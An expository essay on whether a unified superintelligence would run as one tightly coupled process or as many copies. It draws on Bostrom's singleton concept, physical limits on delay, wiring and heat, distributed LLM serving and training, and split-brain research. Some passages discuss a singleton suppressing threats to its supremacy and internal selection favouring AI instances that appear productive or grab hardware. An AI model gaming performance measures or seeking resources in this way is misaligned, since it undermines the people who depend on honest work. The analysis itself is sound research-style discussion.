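# One distributed mind or many copies: two designs for a unified superintelligence

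## The two designs and what "unified" means

A superintelligence is an AI system, so far hypothetical, that far outperforms the best human minds in almost every field. It would run on a great many chips, probably in many buildings and conceivably on several planets, and signals take time to pass between them. This complicates the usual view of a superintelligence as one agent with one set of beliefs and one plan. Its builders, or the system itself, would have to decide how closely the parts work together.

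A unified superintelligence could be built in two broad ways. In a single-process design, the parts exchange state so fast and fully that they run as one computation. In a many-copies design, instances start from the same model and goal, but each keeps its own working state and acts semi-autonomously. Either design might look like a single power from the outside, but they have little in common internally. Anyone who wanted to predict, supervise or resist such a system would need to know which design it used.

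### What a singleton is

The usual word for a system that acts as a single power is "singleton", a term from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom 2005) defines it as a world order with "a single decision-making agency at the highest level". The agency must be able to prevent any threat, internal or external, to its own existence and supremacy, and to control the major features of its domain, such as taxation and the allocation of territory. A government of the whole Earth would not qualify if independent space colonies were close enough to matter, but the universe could hold many singletons if they were too far apart to affect one another.

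This leaves open what the agency consists of. Bostrom's examples include a democratic world republic, a world dictatorship and a superintelligent machine so powerful that nobody could thwart its plans. He wrote that a singleton "need not be monolithic" and could contain many different independent agents with their own goals, as a liberal democracy does. A machine singleton might even run evolutionary algorithms to increase its internal diversity, if that helped it reach its goals. In *The Future of Human Evolution*, Bostrom (2004) had already said that singletons are necessarily monolithic only in the trivial sense of having some mechanism for solving their internal coordination problems.

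One of Bostrom's examples of a singleton fits his definition poorly. If all sufficiently advanced cultures came to accept fundamentally the same values, he would count the values and the cultures together as an "agency" in a broad sense, and so as a singleton. But he also holds that all singletons share one essential property, the ability to solve global coordination problems, and agreement on values does not by itself provide that ability. Two ambulance crews who care equally about the same ten casualties can still both drive to the same one. In the related case of a moral code that spreads to everyone, Bostrom requires the code to be prescriptive enough to produce coordinated behaviour. The case of converging values seems to need the same condition.

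So "singleton" describes what a system can do as a whole. Both designs could qualify, and so could a good many arrangements between them.

### A scale of coupling

The difference between the two designs is coupling, meaning how much of each part's state reaches the other parts, and how quickly it gets there relative to how fast the parts think. A part's state is everything it needs to carry on from where it is, including its memory, current beliefs and half-finished calculations.

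A computer weather forecast is near the tight end of the scale. The forecasters divide the atmosphere into patches and give each patch to a processor. After every time step, each processor sends the values at its borders to its neighbours, and it cannot start the next step until it receives theirs, so the forecast stops if the links are cut. A fleet of delivery robots with identical software is near the loose end. The operator pools the robots' records overnight, but each robot steers by its own cameras and keeps delivering parcels if it loses its radio link.

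The latency and bandwidth of the links limit how tightly the parts can be coupled. Latency is the time a signal takes to travel from one part to another, and bandwidth is the amount of information a link carries per second. They vary independently. A lorry full of hard disks has enormous bandwidth but a latency of hours, whereas a telegraph line has almost no latency but carries only a few words a minute.

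How tightly a system is coupled depends on its communication delays relative to its thinking speed. A one-second delay hardly matters to a system that spends an hour on each step of its reasoning, but it is crippling to one that takes a step every millisecond. If engineers made every chip in a system a thousand times faster without changing the cables, the coupling would become looser.

### Goals, state and decisions

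Arguments about whether a system would be "one mind" often fail to distinguish three properties that do not always occur together. Parts share goals when they work towards the same outcomes. They share state when what one part knows or is computing reaches the others soon enough for them to use it. A system has a single point of decision when one procedure, such as a ruler's order, a vote or a central program, decides what the whole system will do and the parts abide by the result.

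Shared goals, a single point of decision and shared state can each exist without the other two. Bostrom's converging cultures share goals but need not share anything else. His world republic has a single point of decision, though its citizens have different goals and knowledge. Shared state on its own is harder to picture, because no human institution really has it. Two chess programs playing each other on one machine would be an example, if each had full access to the other's memory. Each could follow the other's search move by move while still trying to win.

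Writers on superorganisms, which are groups so well integrated that they behave like one organism, as an ant colony does, have made similar distinctions. *Psychological and Sociological Pre-Adaptations of Humans to the Transition to Superorganisms* (Kesebir, 2019) has separate entries for mechanisms that integrate members through communication and mechanisms that achieve unity of action. It also lists a common fate, low heritable variation within the group, and ways to resolve conflicts of interest in the collective's favour, but not shared goals. A group plausibly needs a common fate and a way to settle conflicts when its members' goals differ.

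A single process has shared state by construction, but its parts may or may not all work towards one goal. A many-copies system starts with shared goals, gives up shared state, and may or may not keep a central decision-maker. Shared goals do not guarantee coordinated decisions, as the ambulance crews show, and shared state does not guarantee shared goals, as the chess programs show. People often overlook this when they assume that copies with the same goal will act as one, or that a system running on one computer must have a single goal.

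### One model, thousands of conversations

Today's language models already combine tight and loose coupling, often on the same chips. A model consists of its weights, billions of numbers that are set during training and normally stay fixed while people use the model. An instance is one running copy of the model, with its own memory and its own context, which is the text of the conversation so far. The hardware also stores an internal record of that text so it doesn't have to reprocess the whole conversation for every new word.

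The largest models do not fit on one chip, so operators split them across several. Aleph Alpha's *DeepSeek Inference Theoretical Model* (2025) describes how this works for models from the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek, which use a "mixture of experts" design. Each layer of the network contains many alternative blocks of weights, called experts, and each token (a word or piece of a word) passes through only a few of them. The operator places different experts on different chips. At every layer, the model selects experts again for each token, and the system sends the token's intermediate result to the chips that hold them, so the chips are very tightly coupled. Chips in the same machine exchange data much faster than chips in separate machines, but the design can still run across several machines. SGLang Team's *Deploying DeepSeek with PD Disaggregation and Large-Scale Expert Parallelism on 96*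 (2025) reports a deployment on 12 machines of 8 chips each, which produced 22,300 tokens of output per second per machine.

Those tokens belong to many separate conversations. Reiner Pope (2026), in the blackboard lecture *The math behind how LLMs are trained and served*, worked through the reason, using a rack of 72 linked chips as the example. (Pope runs a chip startup, MatX.) To produce the next token, the rack has to read the model's weights out of memory, and it also has to read the stored context of every conversation it is serving. With *W* bytes of weights, *B* conversations, *C* bytes of context for each and a memory that delivers *M* bytes per second, the reading takes at least

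(*W* + *B* × *C*) / *M* seconds.

The weights enter this sum once, however many conversations there are, while each conversation adds its own context. A rack that served a single user would have to read all the weights to produce one token, and Pope puts the loss of efficiency at up to a thousandfold. Operators therefore advance a large batch of conversations together, one token each, in steps of about 20 milliseconds.

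Pope estimates the batch size at which calculation takes as long as reading the weights. His answer is roughly 300 times the ratio of the model's total weights to the weights that any one token uses. He takes that ratio to be 8 for DeepSeek's model, which gives a batch of two to three thousand conversations. But his own figures for the model's size, about 700 billion weights in total and 37 billion in use, give a ratio nearer 19 and a batch of more than 5,000. It is safe to say that the batch is in the thousands, but any more exact figure depends on the model.

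The rack thus runs one tightly coupled calculation for thousands of instances that don't communicate with each other. Two conversations may sit side by side in the same chip's memory and exchange nothing, while chips at opposite ends of the rack exchange intermediate results within a single step. Distance limits how tightly parts of a system can be coupled, but within that limit the degree of coupling depends on the design.

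Instances with the same weights do not always behave alike, even before any of them has learned anything. Anthropic serves its Claude models on several makes of chip, and InfoQ (2025) summarised the company's account of three overlapping faults in its servers that summer. One sent requests to the wrong place and, in the worst hour, affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. Another corrupted the output on one type of chip, and a third came from a bug in a compiler, the software that translates programs for the hardware. The symptoms differed between platforms, which made the cause hard to find. These engineering faults show that "identical copies" is an idealisation even when the operator wants the copies to be identical.

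Instances that live longer and keep learning would drift apart for deeper reasons. Divergence means that instances that began the same come to differ more over time in their beliefs, skills or goals. A system can counter it in two main ways, merging and reset. Merging combines what separate instances have learned into one shared model, and it is central to the fully automated company described in *What fully automated firms will look like* (Patel, 2025). Reset deletes an instance and replaces it with a fresh copy of a saved state. *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (Shulman, 2010) describes reset as a way to keep software copies of human minds loyal to a common cause. Reset loses whatever the instance learned, while merging keeps it, including anything harmful to the rest of the system.

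### When copying leads to selection

Evolutionary biologists usually give three conditions for natural selection. Members of a population must vary in some trait, offspring must tend to inherit the trait from their parents, and the trait must cause members that have it to leave more offspring than members without it. When all three conditions hold, the trait becomes more common, whether or not anyone intends or benefits from the change. The conditions are not limited to living things.

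Even a small copying advantage can spread a trait quickly if copying is frequent. Suppose one instance in a million has a quirk that gets it 10% more copies than the others in each round of copying, and every copy inherits the quirk. The ratio of quirky to ordinary instances then grows by a factor of 1.1 each round and reaches one to one after about 145 rounds, or six days at one round an hour. This calculation assumes perfect inheritance and no interference, so it shows how fast unopposed selection would proceed and is not a forecast for any real system.

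Variation looks like the easiest of the conditions to prevent, but it could still arise in a superintelligence that copies parts of itself without error. A computer can check a copy against the original before running it, and Bostrom grants that an advanced civilisation could make copying errors negligible. However, he argues that instances will also change as they learn, acquire new abilities or combine modules in new ways, and he doubts that anyone could predict all the results. The only sure way to stop these changes might be to forbid growth and experiment altogether.

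The system has more control over inheritance. What an instance learns outlives it only if the system saves the changed state and starts new copies from it, merges it into the shared model, or lets it pass to other instances through something like shared notes. Today's chat instances mostly don't meet this condition. Thousands of conversations differ from one another, but when one ends, usually no later instance inherits its context. An operator who trains the next model on records of past conversations allows a limited form of inheritance. Human companies are similar. The essayist Gwern Branwen, whom Patel quotes, observes that companies vary a great deal and undergo selection but cannot replicate themselves because they consist of people. He argues that this is why the descendants of one superb company have not taken over every market.

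Unequal reproduction is the condition that would be hardest to avoid in a working system. Hardware is limited, so the system must run more copies of some instances than of others, and it will presumably favour those that score well on some measure of performance. This deliberate selection may serve the system's goal well, but the measure can differ from the goal. An instance that is good at appearing productive, or at securing hardware, can then be copied as much as one that does useful work. The result is internal selection, in which parts, copies or patterns that are better at persisting or being copied become more common inside the system, whether or not this serves its goal.

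The definition includes patterns because what spreads could be smaller than a whole instance, such as a module, a stored note or a habit of reasoning, and a single process might contain all of these. Internal selection also affects whether a singleton remains one, since Bostrom's definition requires the power to prevent threats from within. He argued in 2004 that a singleton could be sure of its stability only if it regulated its "internal ecology of agents", for instance by taxing some types of agent or banning the most dangerous. Kesebir's low heritable variation would protect it more directly, because selection requires members to differ in traits they pass on.

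### Two questions

The first question is why a system would have to choose between the designs. A system with instant and unlimited links could run as one process at any size and never need semi-autonomous copies. Real links have latency and limited bandwidth, and some situations require action before instructions could arrive, so at some distance or speed of thought the system can no longer run as a single process. The second question is which design is more exposed to internal selection.

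The AI researcher Beren Millidge raises both questions in the talk *When Does Competition Lead to Recognizable Values* (2026), asking how large a "super-mind" could grow given the speed of light and calling selection inside it "mind cancer". Bostrom had already raised the second question in 2004, for singletons of every kind. Shulman took it up for brain emulations, and for intelligent software more generally in his Oxford seminar *Evolutionary pressures on the values of brain emulations or artificial intelligence* (2010).

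## How signal delay, wiring and heat limit the size of a single process

A single process can be no larger than the distance its signals can travel in the time its parts can wait for them. The futurist Anders Sandberg worked out this limit for "Jupiter brains", hypothetical planet-sized computers, in the blog post *Just how efficient can a Jupiter brain be?*. The physics behind the limit is well established, but it is much less clear how long the parts of a mind can wait.

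### The delay limit

Take a sphere of radius *R* filled with processors. Its two most distant points are 2*R* apart, and no signal travels faster than light, whose speed *c* is about 300,000 kilometres per second. A message between those points therefore takes at least 2*R*/*c*. Let *t* be the cycle time, which is how long a part takes over one step of its own work. If every part needs the results of every other part's last step before it starts the next, the message must arrive within one cycle:

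2*R*/*c* ≤ *t*, so *R* ≤ *tc*/2.

If a part has to send a request and get a reply within the cycle, the signal makes the trip twice and the limit falls to *tc*/4. Both limits are for the worst case, in which the two parts are on opposite sides of the sphere. The average distance between two random points inside it is 36*R*/35, about half the diameter, so a typical message takes about half as long as one that crosses the full diameter.

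The rule that messages must arrive within one cycle is a design assumption, and Sandberg says the acceptable delay depends on what the system is for. He uses the ratio of transmission time to cycle time. If the ratio is far below one, a designer could make the system larger or faster and still keep its parts synchronized. If it is far above one, each part must either wait or work with outdated information.

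In both brains and microprocessors, the ratio of signal travel time to cycle time is not far from one. Signals in the human brain take from a few milliseconds to about 100 milliseconds to travel, and neurons fire at most about 100 times a second, so the ratio lies between about 0.1 and 10. Signals cross a microprocessor in about 0.3 nanoseconds (billionths of a second), and its cycle lasts about one nanosecond, so the ratio is about 0.3. Engineers choose a chip's clock speed so that signals arrive in time. Evolution may have balanced the size of brains against their speed in a similar way.

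The figure for brains depends heavily on the cycle length chosen. The lecture notes *Matrioshka Brains*, which draw on an earlier paper by Sandberg, also arrive at a ratio of one, but with a cycle of 1 millisecond. *The largest cognitive systems will be optoelectronic* (Shainline, 2018) uses a cycle more than a hundred times longer, based on the slow rhythms that seem to integrate information across the cortex. For one region to influence another within a single cycle, the two can be at most *v*/*f* apart, where *v* is the signal speed and *f* the frequency. With signals at 2 metres per second and a rhythm of 6 cycles per second, that gives 33 centimetres. The human cortex, unfolded, would make a square with sides of about 31 centimetres.

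This match is good but partly lucky, because the rhythm ranges from 4 to 8 cycles per second, which would allow anything from 25 to 50 centimetres, and the real cortex is folded inside a skull. It still supports the idea that signal delay limits the size of brains, at least to within a factor of a few.

The limit is tighter for computers because long-distance links mostly use glass fibre. Light in fibre travels at about two thirds of its speed in a vacuum and takes 5 microseconds (millionths of a second) per kilometre, according to *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* by Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI. The table gives the largest radius for several cycle times, assuming that signals travel in straight lines and nothing else adds delay.

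| Cycle time | Light speed, one way | Light speed, with reply | Fibre, one way | Fibre, with reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 nanosecond | 15 cm | 7.5 cm | 10 cm | 5 cm |
| 1 microsecond | 150 m | 75 m | 100 m | 50 m |
| 1 millisecond | 150 km | 75 km | 100 km | 50 km |
| 10 milliseconds | 1,500 km | 750 km | 1,000 km | 500 km |
| 40 milliseconds | 6,000 km | 3,000 km | 4,000 km | 2,000 km |
| 1 second | 150,000 km | 75,000 km | 100,000 km | 50,000 km |

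An Earth-sized system needs a cycle of about 0.04 seconds, or 25 cycles per second, if signals can go straight through the planet. Cables have to follow the surface, and a signal in fibre takes a tenth of a second to travel the 20,000 kilometres halfway round the world.

When the table is applied to a mixture-of-experts language model, the relevant cycle is the time per layer, because each token makes a round trip to its experts' chips at one layer after another. Pope's rack produces a token for each conversation about every 20 milliseconds, and DeepSeek-V3 has 61 layers, according to *Topology-Aware Data Movement for Disaggregated GPU Inference* (2026). At that speed, each layer has a third of a millisecond, which limits the radius to about 16 kilometres in fibre even if the chips calculated instantly. A cycle of the full 20 milliseconds would allow 2,000 kilometres. So a single model that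 answers at today's speeds could cover a city at most, if its designers scattered the experts over the whole area.

### Wiring

The links between the parts also take up space, and their share of the volume grows with the system. Suppose every processor has the same number of links to distant parts. A system with eight times as many processors has eight times as many links, and each link is twice as long because the system is twice as wide. The links therefore fill sixteen times the volume, while the processors fill eight times. In general, the volume of wiring grows as the 4/3 power of the volume of processors.

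Brains come close to this rule. *Communication in Neuronal Networks* (Laughlin and Sejnowski, 2003) reports that across 59 mammal species, the volume of white matter, the brain's long-distance wiring, grows as about the 1.23 power of the volume of grey matter, which does most of the processing. The exponent is slightly less than 4/3 because the cortex is a little thicker in larger brains. White matter takes up 44% of the volume of the human cortex. If a cortex with a thousand times as much grey matter as ours followed the same curve, wiring would fill about 80% of it, though no mammal's cortex is anywhere near that size.

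The brain needs this much wiring even though its long-range links are very sparse. Two neurons in the same millimetre-wide column of cortex have about a one in a hundred chance of a direct connection, while distant neurons have about a one in a million chance. Thinner nerve fibres would save space, but signals travel more slowly along them. Thicker fibres are faster but push the neurons further apart. Laughlin and Sejnowski cite an analysis in which local delays are shortest when wiring fills about 60% of the grey matter, which is close to the actual share.

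Sandberg (1999), in *The physics of information processing superobjects*, examined the same problem with a design called Zeus, a nearly solid 9,000-kilometre sphere of diamond-like material. Only the outermost 1.35 kilometres contain processors and memory. Optical links fill almost all the rest, more than 99.9% of the volume, even though only 1% of the links are long-range. Placing the processors near the surface also lengthens delays, because two random points on the surface of a sphere are on average about 30% further apart than two random points inside it. The delay limit in Sandberg's blog post leaves out wiring, as he acknowledges, so a real system would have to be smaller than the table allows or have very few long-range links.

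### Heat

Processors turn power into heat, and a larger system has more trouble getting rid of it. If each cubic metre produces *P* watts, a sphere produces (4/3)π*R*³*P* in total. A surface at absolute temperature *T* radiates σ*T*⁴ watts per square metre, where σ is a physical constant (5.67 × 10⁻⁸), and the sphere has 4π*R*² of surface. Setting the two equal gives the largest radius that radiation alone can cool:

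*R* = 3σ*T*⁴/*P*.

Sandberg evaluates this formula at 3,600 kelvin, above which molecular matter melts. A solid ball of processors that gave off 100 watts per cubic centimetre, his figure for electronics like today's, could have a radius of at most 29 centimetres. At the power density of a human brain, the radius could reach 2 kilometres. Both limits are generous because no existing processor works at 3,600 kelvin. At room temperature, the limit for a ball with the brain's power density is about 10 centimetres.

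Pumped coolant carries off far more heat, but the pipes take up room. Sandberg considers a sphere of hypothetical low-power processors, one kilometre in radius and cooled by superfluid helium. His equation leaves about half a percent of the volume for processors. (His post gives a tenth of a percent, apparently because of an arithmetic error.) Signals have to cross the rest of the volume, which is taken up by plumbing.

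Data centres already face a milder version of this problem, and their main difficulty is getting enough power. NVIDIA specifies a 100-megawatt site for 40,000 of its Rubin chips, or 2.5 kilowatts per chip. Epoch AI considered a training run that would need 10 gigawatts, a hundred times as much. No US power plant in its survey had more than about 800 megawatts to spare, so it spread the hypothetical run over 23 sites. Power and cooling needs therefore favour spreading a large system out, even though greater distances increase signal delay.

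### Running slower to grow larger

Slowing a system down raises both limits on its size. If the cycle takes twice as long, the delay limit doubles. The heat limit can grow even faster. Sandberg assumes nearly reversible circuits, which waste less energy per operation when they run slowly, so their power falls with the square of speed. One of his designs, cooled by radiation alone, can have a radius of 470 metres at full speed. At 3% of full speed, it gives off a thousandth as much heat per cubic metre and can have a radius of 470 kilometres. Each processor is about 30 times slower, but there are a billion times as many, so the whole system does roughly 30 million times more computation per second.

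It is also less unified. A region small enough to stay synchronized can now be about 30 times wider, but the whole system is 1,000 times wider, so it contains about 30,000 times as many such regions. A designer who only wanted to maximize computation would end up with a system that could not run as one process at the speed of its own processors.

A large process also reacts slowly. If a decision takes a hundred cycles, an Earth-sized process with a 40-millisecond cycle needs four seconds, or eight if each step involves a reply. A process 15 centimetres in radius with a nanosecond cycle needs a ten-millionth of a second. The large process may reach a much better decision, because far more calculation goes into each step. The delay is harmless for a question about next year's energy supply, but it could be fatal during an attack on the process's own network. Processors near the attack could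 respond sooner, but only if they had the authority to act without the rest.

### How much has to cross

The delay limit treats messages as if they had no length. Real messages also take time to feed into the link. If *M* is the amount of data that must cross in each cycle and *B* the bandwidth, the condition becomes

2*R*/*v* + *M*/*B* ≤ *t*,

where *v* is the signal speed in the link. If *M*/*B* is already longer than the cycle, the parts cannot stay in step at any distance. More cables can increase *B*, but they do nothing for the first term.

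A model's internal record of a conversation, the KV cache, is one example of state. For the 70-billion-parameter version of the open model Llama 3, *Topology-Aware Data Movement for Disaggregated GPU Inference* gives its size as 1.3 gigabytes (GB) for about 4,000 tokens. The next table shows how long this much data takes to cross various links, excluding the signal's travel time. The same paper gives the link speeds for the H100, an older NVIDIA chip, and for connections between data centres. The figures for Rubin come from NVIDIA and from Tom's Hardware's *Examining Nvidia's 60 exaflop Vera Rubin POD*, and the figure for the home connection comes from Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale*.

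| Link | Bandwidth (GB per second) | Time to move 1.3 GB |
|---|---|---|
| Rubin chip to others in its rack | 3,600 | 0.4 milliseconds |
| H100 chip to others in its machine | 900 | 1.4 milliseconds |
| Rubin chip to other racks | 200 | 6.5 milliseconds |
| H100 chip to other machines | 50 | 26 milliseconds |
| Between data centres | 12.5 | 104 milliseconds |
| Home internet upload | 0.0075 | about 3 minutes |

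The 3,600 figure counts traffic in both directions, so a one-way transfer in the rack may take twice as long as the table shows. Even so, bandwidth falls roughly tenfold at the edge of the rack. Signal delay also grows with distance, from about 5 microseconds between machines to about 100 between data centres, the time a signal takes to travel through 20 kilometres of fibre. But feeding the 1.3 GB into the link between data centres takes about 100 milliseconds, a thousand times longer than the signal delay and about as long as a signal in fibre takes to travel halfway round the world.

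Prasanna (2026), in *When Does Distributed AI Inference Need More Wide-Area Bandwidth?*, estimated that the computing power of AI chips grows by about 48% a year and network capacity by only 25–32%. Prasanna works for Lightstorm, a network operator that sells such capacity. If the estimate holds and designs stay the same, the parts of these systems will become less tightly coupled with each generation of hardware.

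Newer model designs can need less bandwidth, however. Prasanna compared versions of a 70-billion-parameter model that differ in how much they store per token. Sending this stored state for 4,000 tokens to another site within 40 milliseconds takes 2,147 gigabits per second with the oldest method but 268 with one that is now common. If the receiving site has the text, it can recalculate the state instead. With the newer method, sending is faster than recalculating only above about 9–14 gigabits per second. So parts of a system can sometimes share state by exchanging a short record and repeating the work, which uses less bandwidth but more computation.

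### One model across several sites

Engineers have begun to run single models across data centres, mostly by splitting the work where little data has to pass between sites. To answer a request, a model first reads the whole prompt and builds the KV cache, then writes the reply token by token. *Prefill-as-a-Service* (2026), from the Chinese AI company Moonshot AI and Tsinghua University, put the reading of long prompts in one cluster and the writing in another, so the cache had to be sent between them. For prompts of 32,000 tokens, the conventional model MiniMax-M2.5 generated about 60 gigabits of cache per second on one eight-chip machine, while MiMo-V2-Flash, whose layers mostly keep a small record of bounded size, generated less than 5. With an internal model of this second kind, the split system handled 54% more requests than a conventional system, or about 15% more at equal cost.

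*PDD* (2026) examines the same split and describes requests where the transfer takes 1 to 20 seconds and accounts for most of the waiting time. Keeping earlier state at the receiving site can cut the bandwidth needed up to tenfold. In both systems, though, the state crosses once per request and the second site then continues alone, which is very different from a computation that exchanges state between sites at every layer.

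Training offers a better test, because all the parts must keep the same weights. In data parallelism, the common method, each site holds a copy of the model and trains it on its own share of the data. The sites then combine their gradients, which are the weight corrections computed from their data, and all apply the same update. Two analyses of how far this method can be extended seem to contradict each other.

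In *Modeling the Impact of Fiber Latency on Compute-Communication Overlap*, Papavasileiou, Prabhakar and colleagues (2026) at Corning, which makes optical fibre, simulated training in two data centres up to 1,000 kilometres apart. The most useful range was 10–100 kilometres. At 1,000 kilometres, training a 175-billion-parameter model took about 26 times as long as at 0.3 kilometres on H100 chips, but only about 4 times as long on older A100s, which are roughly a third as fast, because faster chips finish computing sooner and then wait for data. In a smaller simulated system, doubling the bandwidth raised efficiency by less than one percentage point, so the slowdown came from delay. Hollow-core fibre, in which light travels at nearly its speed in a vacuum, cut the slowdown on H100s from 26-fold to about 17-fold.

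Epoch AI, by contrast, concluded that a training run over 4,800 kilometres of fibre would take at most 5% longer than one at a single site. Its hypothetical model has 72 trillion parameters and processes batches so large that each takes about five seconds. Combining the gradients takes about 220 milliseconds, of which signal travel takes 24. Nearly all the rest is spent sending the data through links that carry 6 petabits per second, thirty times the capacity of a major transatlantic cable. Epoch AI estimated that the network would cost 410 million dollars, under 1% of the cost of building the data centres.

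The main difference is how often the sites have to wait for each other. The Corning simulation synchronises layer by layer, so every step includes many signal trips between sites, while Epoch AI's plan needs one round of communication per five-second batch. Both results fit the delay limit, but each distance has to be read together with its cycle time. Epoch AI's plan is a calculation for a system that nobody has built, though Epoch AI reports that NVIDIA has tested training a 340-billion-parameter model across two data centres 1,000 kilometres apart. Synchronising even less often would allow greater distances, but the copies would diverge between synchronisations.

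Spreading the layers of one copy over several sites is harder, since each site must wait for the previous one's output. *Bandwidth-Aware and Cost-Efficient Pipeline Parallel Scheduling in Geo-Distributed LLM Training* (2026) describes how slow links between regions leave processors idle. *GeoPipe* (2025) tries to avoid this with a dedicated optical network between the data centres.

### Fast regions inside a slow whole

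Sandberg suggests that systems could still grow beyond the size set by the delay limit if they were divided into a hierarchy of subsystems, each synchronised internally, that communicate on slower timescales. The whole system could then be very large and very slow, even though its subsystems ran fast.

Meta has built something like this for training. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) describes a cluster that spans several buildings. The delay between chips is 7 times as long across racks as within one rack, 15 times as long across zones of a building, and 30 times as long across buildings. Meta therefore keeps each copy of the model, which occupies thousands of chips, inside one building. Only gradients cross between buildings, once per training step, which takes about 20 seconds.

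The hierarchy also helps with breakdowns. With 100,000 chips, Meta expects a failure every 18 minutes. If all the chips run in lockstep, each failure stops all of them for up to 10 minutes, so they do useful work only 44% of the time. If the other copies can keep running while one restarts, the share rises to 80%.

By the definition in the previous section, Meta's training run still seems to count as a single process, with a 20-second cycle. In each cycle the copies work separately, but only to prepare their contributions to the next update, and afterwards they all hold the same weights.

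Shainline's largest design is a harder case. It covers the Earth and is divided into thousands of regions, each the size of a data centre. Each region integrates its information every microsecond, and the whole system integrates the regions a few times per second. A hierarchy does not by itself prevent a system from being one mind, since the brain also has fast local rhythms and slower global ones. But if the brain's local rhythm is the 20–80 cycles per second that Laughlin and Sejnowski mention, it fits perhaps 3 to 20 local cycles into each global one. Shainline's regions would go through well over a hundred thousand local cycles in each global one. A region could form a plan, carry it out and revise it several times before the rest of the system learned of it.

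At greater distances, Shainline expects a group of minds rather than a single one. Light can take several seconds or longer to pass between asteroids, so computers spread over an asteroid belt would form a "community of cognitive entities" whose messages resembled human speech. Sandberg, replying to a reader's question below his post, said that a Jupiter brain might be either one gigantic intellect or a society of minds.

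Whether an Earth-sized system is one process or many copies depends on both its hardware and whether its regions must wait for the next global exchange before they act. A system whose regions wait can still be one process, but it reacts no faster than that exchange allows. Letting regions act sooner cuts the response time to microseconds, but the system then starts to resemble the many-copies design.

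## How much bandwidth a unified mind needs: evidence from divided and joined brains

Signal delay limits how far apart the parts of a single process can be, but it doesn't determine how much information they have to exchange. Nobody can test this on a superintelligence, but surgeons have come close to testing it on people by cutting the main connection between the two halves of the brain and, in a few cases, leaving a small piece intact. There are few such patients, and the researchers who study them disagree about how many minds each patient has.

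### The main cable and the operation that cuts it

The corpus callosum is a thick band of nerve fibres that joins the left and right hemispheres of the brain. The psychologist Michael Miller, quoted in *New findings in split-brain science* (Fernandez, 2025), says it contains about 250 million axons, the long fibres that carry signals away from neurons. *The Corpus Callosum and the Visual Cortex* gives 170–190 million, from a count published in 1954, and Fabri and Polonara (2023) give a range of 200 to 800 million.

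Since the 1940s, surgeons have occasionally cut this band to treat severe epilepsy, because seizures can spread across it from one hemisphere to the other. The operation is called a callosotomy, and researchers call people who have had it split-brain patients. Smaller connections deep in the brain survive the surgery.

In the 1960s, Roger Sperry and his student Michael Gazzaniga at Caltech found ways to show a stimulus to only one hemisphere. Each hemisphere receives visual input from the opposite side of the point a person is looking at. It also receives touch mainly from the opposite hand and controls that hand's fine movements. So the experimenters had the patient look at a central point while they flashed a picture to one side, too briefly for the eyes to move, or they put an object into one hand out of sight. In most people only the left hemisphere can speak, so a spoken answer shows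 what the left hemisphere has learned, while the right hemisphere can answer with the left hand.

A split-brain patient can name a comb held in the right hand. When the comb is in the left hand, the patient can't say what it is but, if asked to use it, will run it through their hair. *Split-Brain* (de Haan, Corballis and colleagues, 2020) describes a patient known as Joe, who drew a cowboy hat with his left hand after the word "Texas" appeared on his left, and had no idea why. *Unifying control over the body* (Volz, Hillyard and colleagues, 2018) reports another experiment with Joe, whom researchers usually call J.W., in which he saw "hot" on one side and "dog" on the other. His left hand drew a fire and then a dog on top of it, but never the food, which would have required bringing both words together in one place.

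Separating the hemispheres can even speed up visual search. In a 1994 experiment that Volz and colleagues describe, split-brain patients found a target among other shapes about twice as fast when the shapes were divided between the two sides of the screen. People with intact brains gained nothing from the division. The patients' hemispheres seemed to search in parallel, a benefit that a designer would hope to get from separate copies.

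### Divided perception, joint action

Some observations never fitted the idea of two minds. Patients said they felt unchanged after the operation, and they behaved normally around other people. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because in daily life the eyes move constantly, so both hemispheres see much the same things. But some laboratory results didn't fit the idea either.

Pinto, Neville and colleagues (2017), in *Split brain: Divided perception but undivided consciousness*, tested two patients whose scans confirmed a complete cut. In all five experiments, according to The Psychologist, the patient answered either aloud or by pointing. The patients could report that something had appeared, and where, anywhere in the visual field, and they did equally well with either hand or in words. This held even when they were confident of their answers. The textbook account predicts that the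 left hand should do best with things on the left, and the right hand and the voice with things on the right. However, the patients could not compare pictures on opposite sides. Pinto's team concluded that the surgery divides perception but leaves one conscious perceiver.

The review by de Haan's group is a fair guide to what both camps accept, because its twelve authors include Pinto and his critic Lukas Volz. Every patient tested so far can detect and locate a stimulus on either side. Most can tell whether two line segments on opposite sides would meet if extended, and whether two dots flashed in succession look like one moving dot, but most cannot say whether two shapes on opposite sides match. In one study, patients could identify letters on either side with either hand, but mostly failed to compare the same letters when they appeared on opposite sides.

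An older experiment in the de Haan review separates perception from action more clearly. The experimenters showed patients a face made from the left half of one face and the right half of another. Patients mostly used the right half when naming the face and the left half when picking out a matching picture, whichever hand they pointed with. Each hemisphere seemed to be judging its own half-face, but the whole body acted on whichever judgement suited the task. The reviewers conclude that perception is largely split, while the choice and control of responses remain largely unified under certain conditions.

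University of Amsterdam's *Split brain does not lead to split consciousness* (2017) reports Pinto's estimate that the hemispheres of a split-brain patient exchange "perhaps 1 bit per second". A bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. Two bits can specify which quarter of a screen a dot is in, but a recognisable picture takes thousands. If the estimate is even roughly right, it would explain why these patients are good at reporting where something is but bad at judging whether two things match.

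### How the halves might keep in step

Researchers agree that some information still passes between the hemispheres after the cut. They disagree about the route, which matters because some routes suggest one agent with poor internal communication and others suggest two agents that cooperate well.

One possible route between the hemispheres is the superior colliculus, a midbrain structure that combines visual information from both and sends signals to both. Work on split-brain monkeys in the 1960s suggested that the midbrain carries rough information about where things are. *Interhemispheric functional connectivity* discusses a patient whose hemispheres still showed coordinated activity in visual and other areas four decades after surgery, and attributes this to connections deep in the brain.

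Little information may need to cross between the hemispheres at all. Each hemisphere has some control over the arm on its own side, especially the upper arm, which may be enough for simple pointing. A right hemisphere that sees a dot on the left could then steer the right arm towards it without help from the left hemisphere. Similarly, it is likely that J.W.'s right hemisphere directed the left hand to draw the fire and the left hemisphere directed the same hand to draw the dog. Control of the same-side arm cannot explain correct spoken answers about things on the left.

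Volz and his co-authors favour a third route, cross-cueing, in which one hemisphere makes a small movement, perhaps of the eyes or face, and the other picks it up. Patient L.B. could name any digit from 2 to 9 that appeared on his left, but he took longer for larger digits. He admitted that he counted silently until one number "stood out". When L.B. and another patient had only two numbers to choose between, they took 200–300 milliseconds longer to name one on the left than one on the right.

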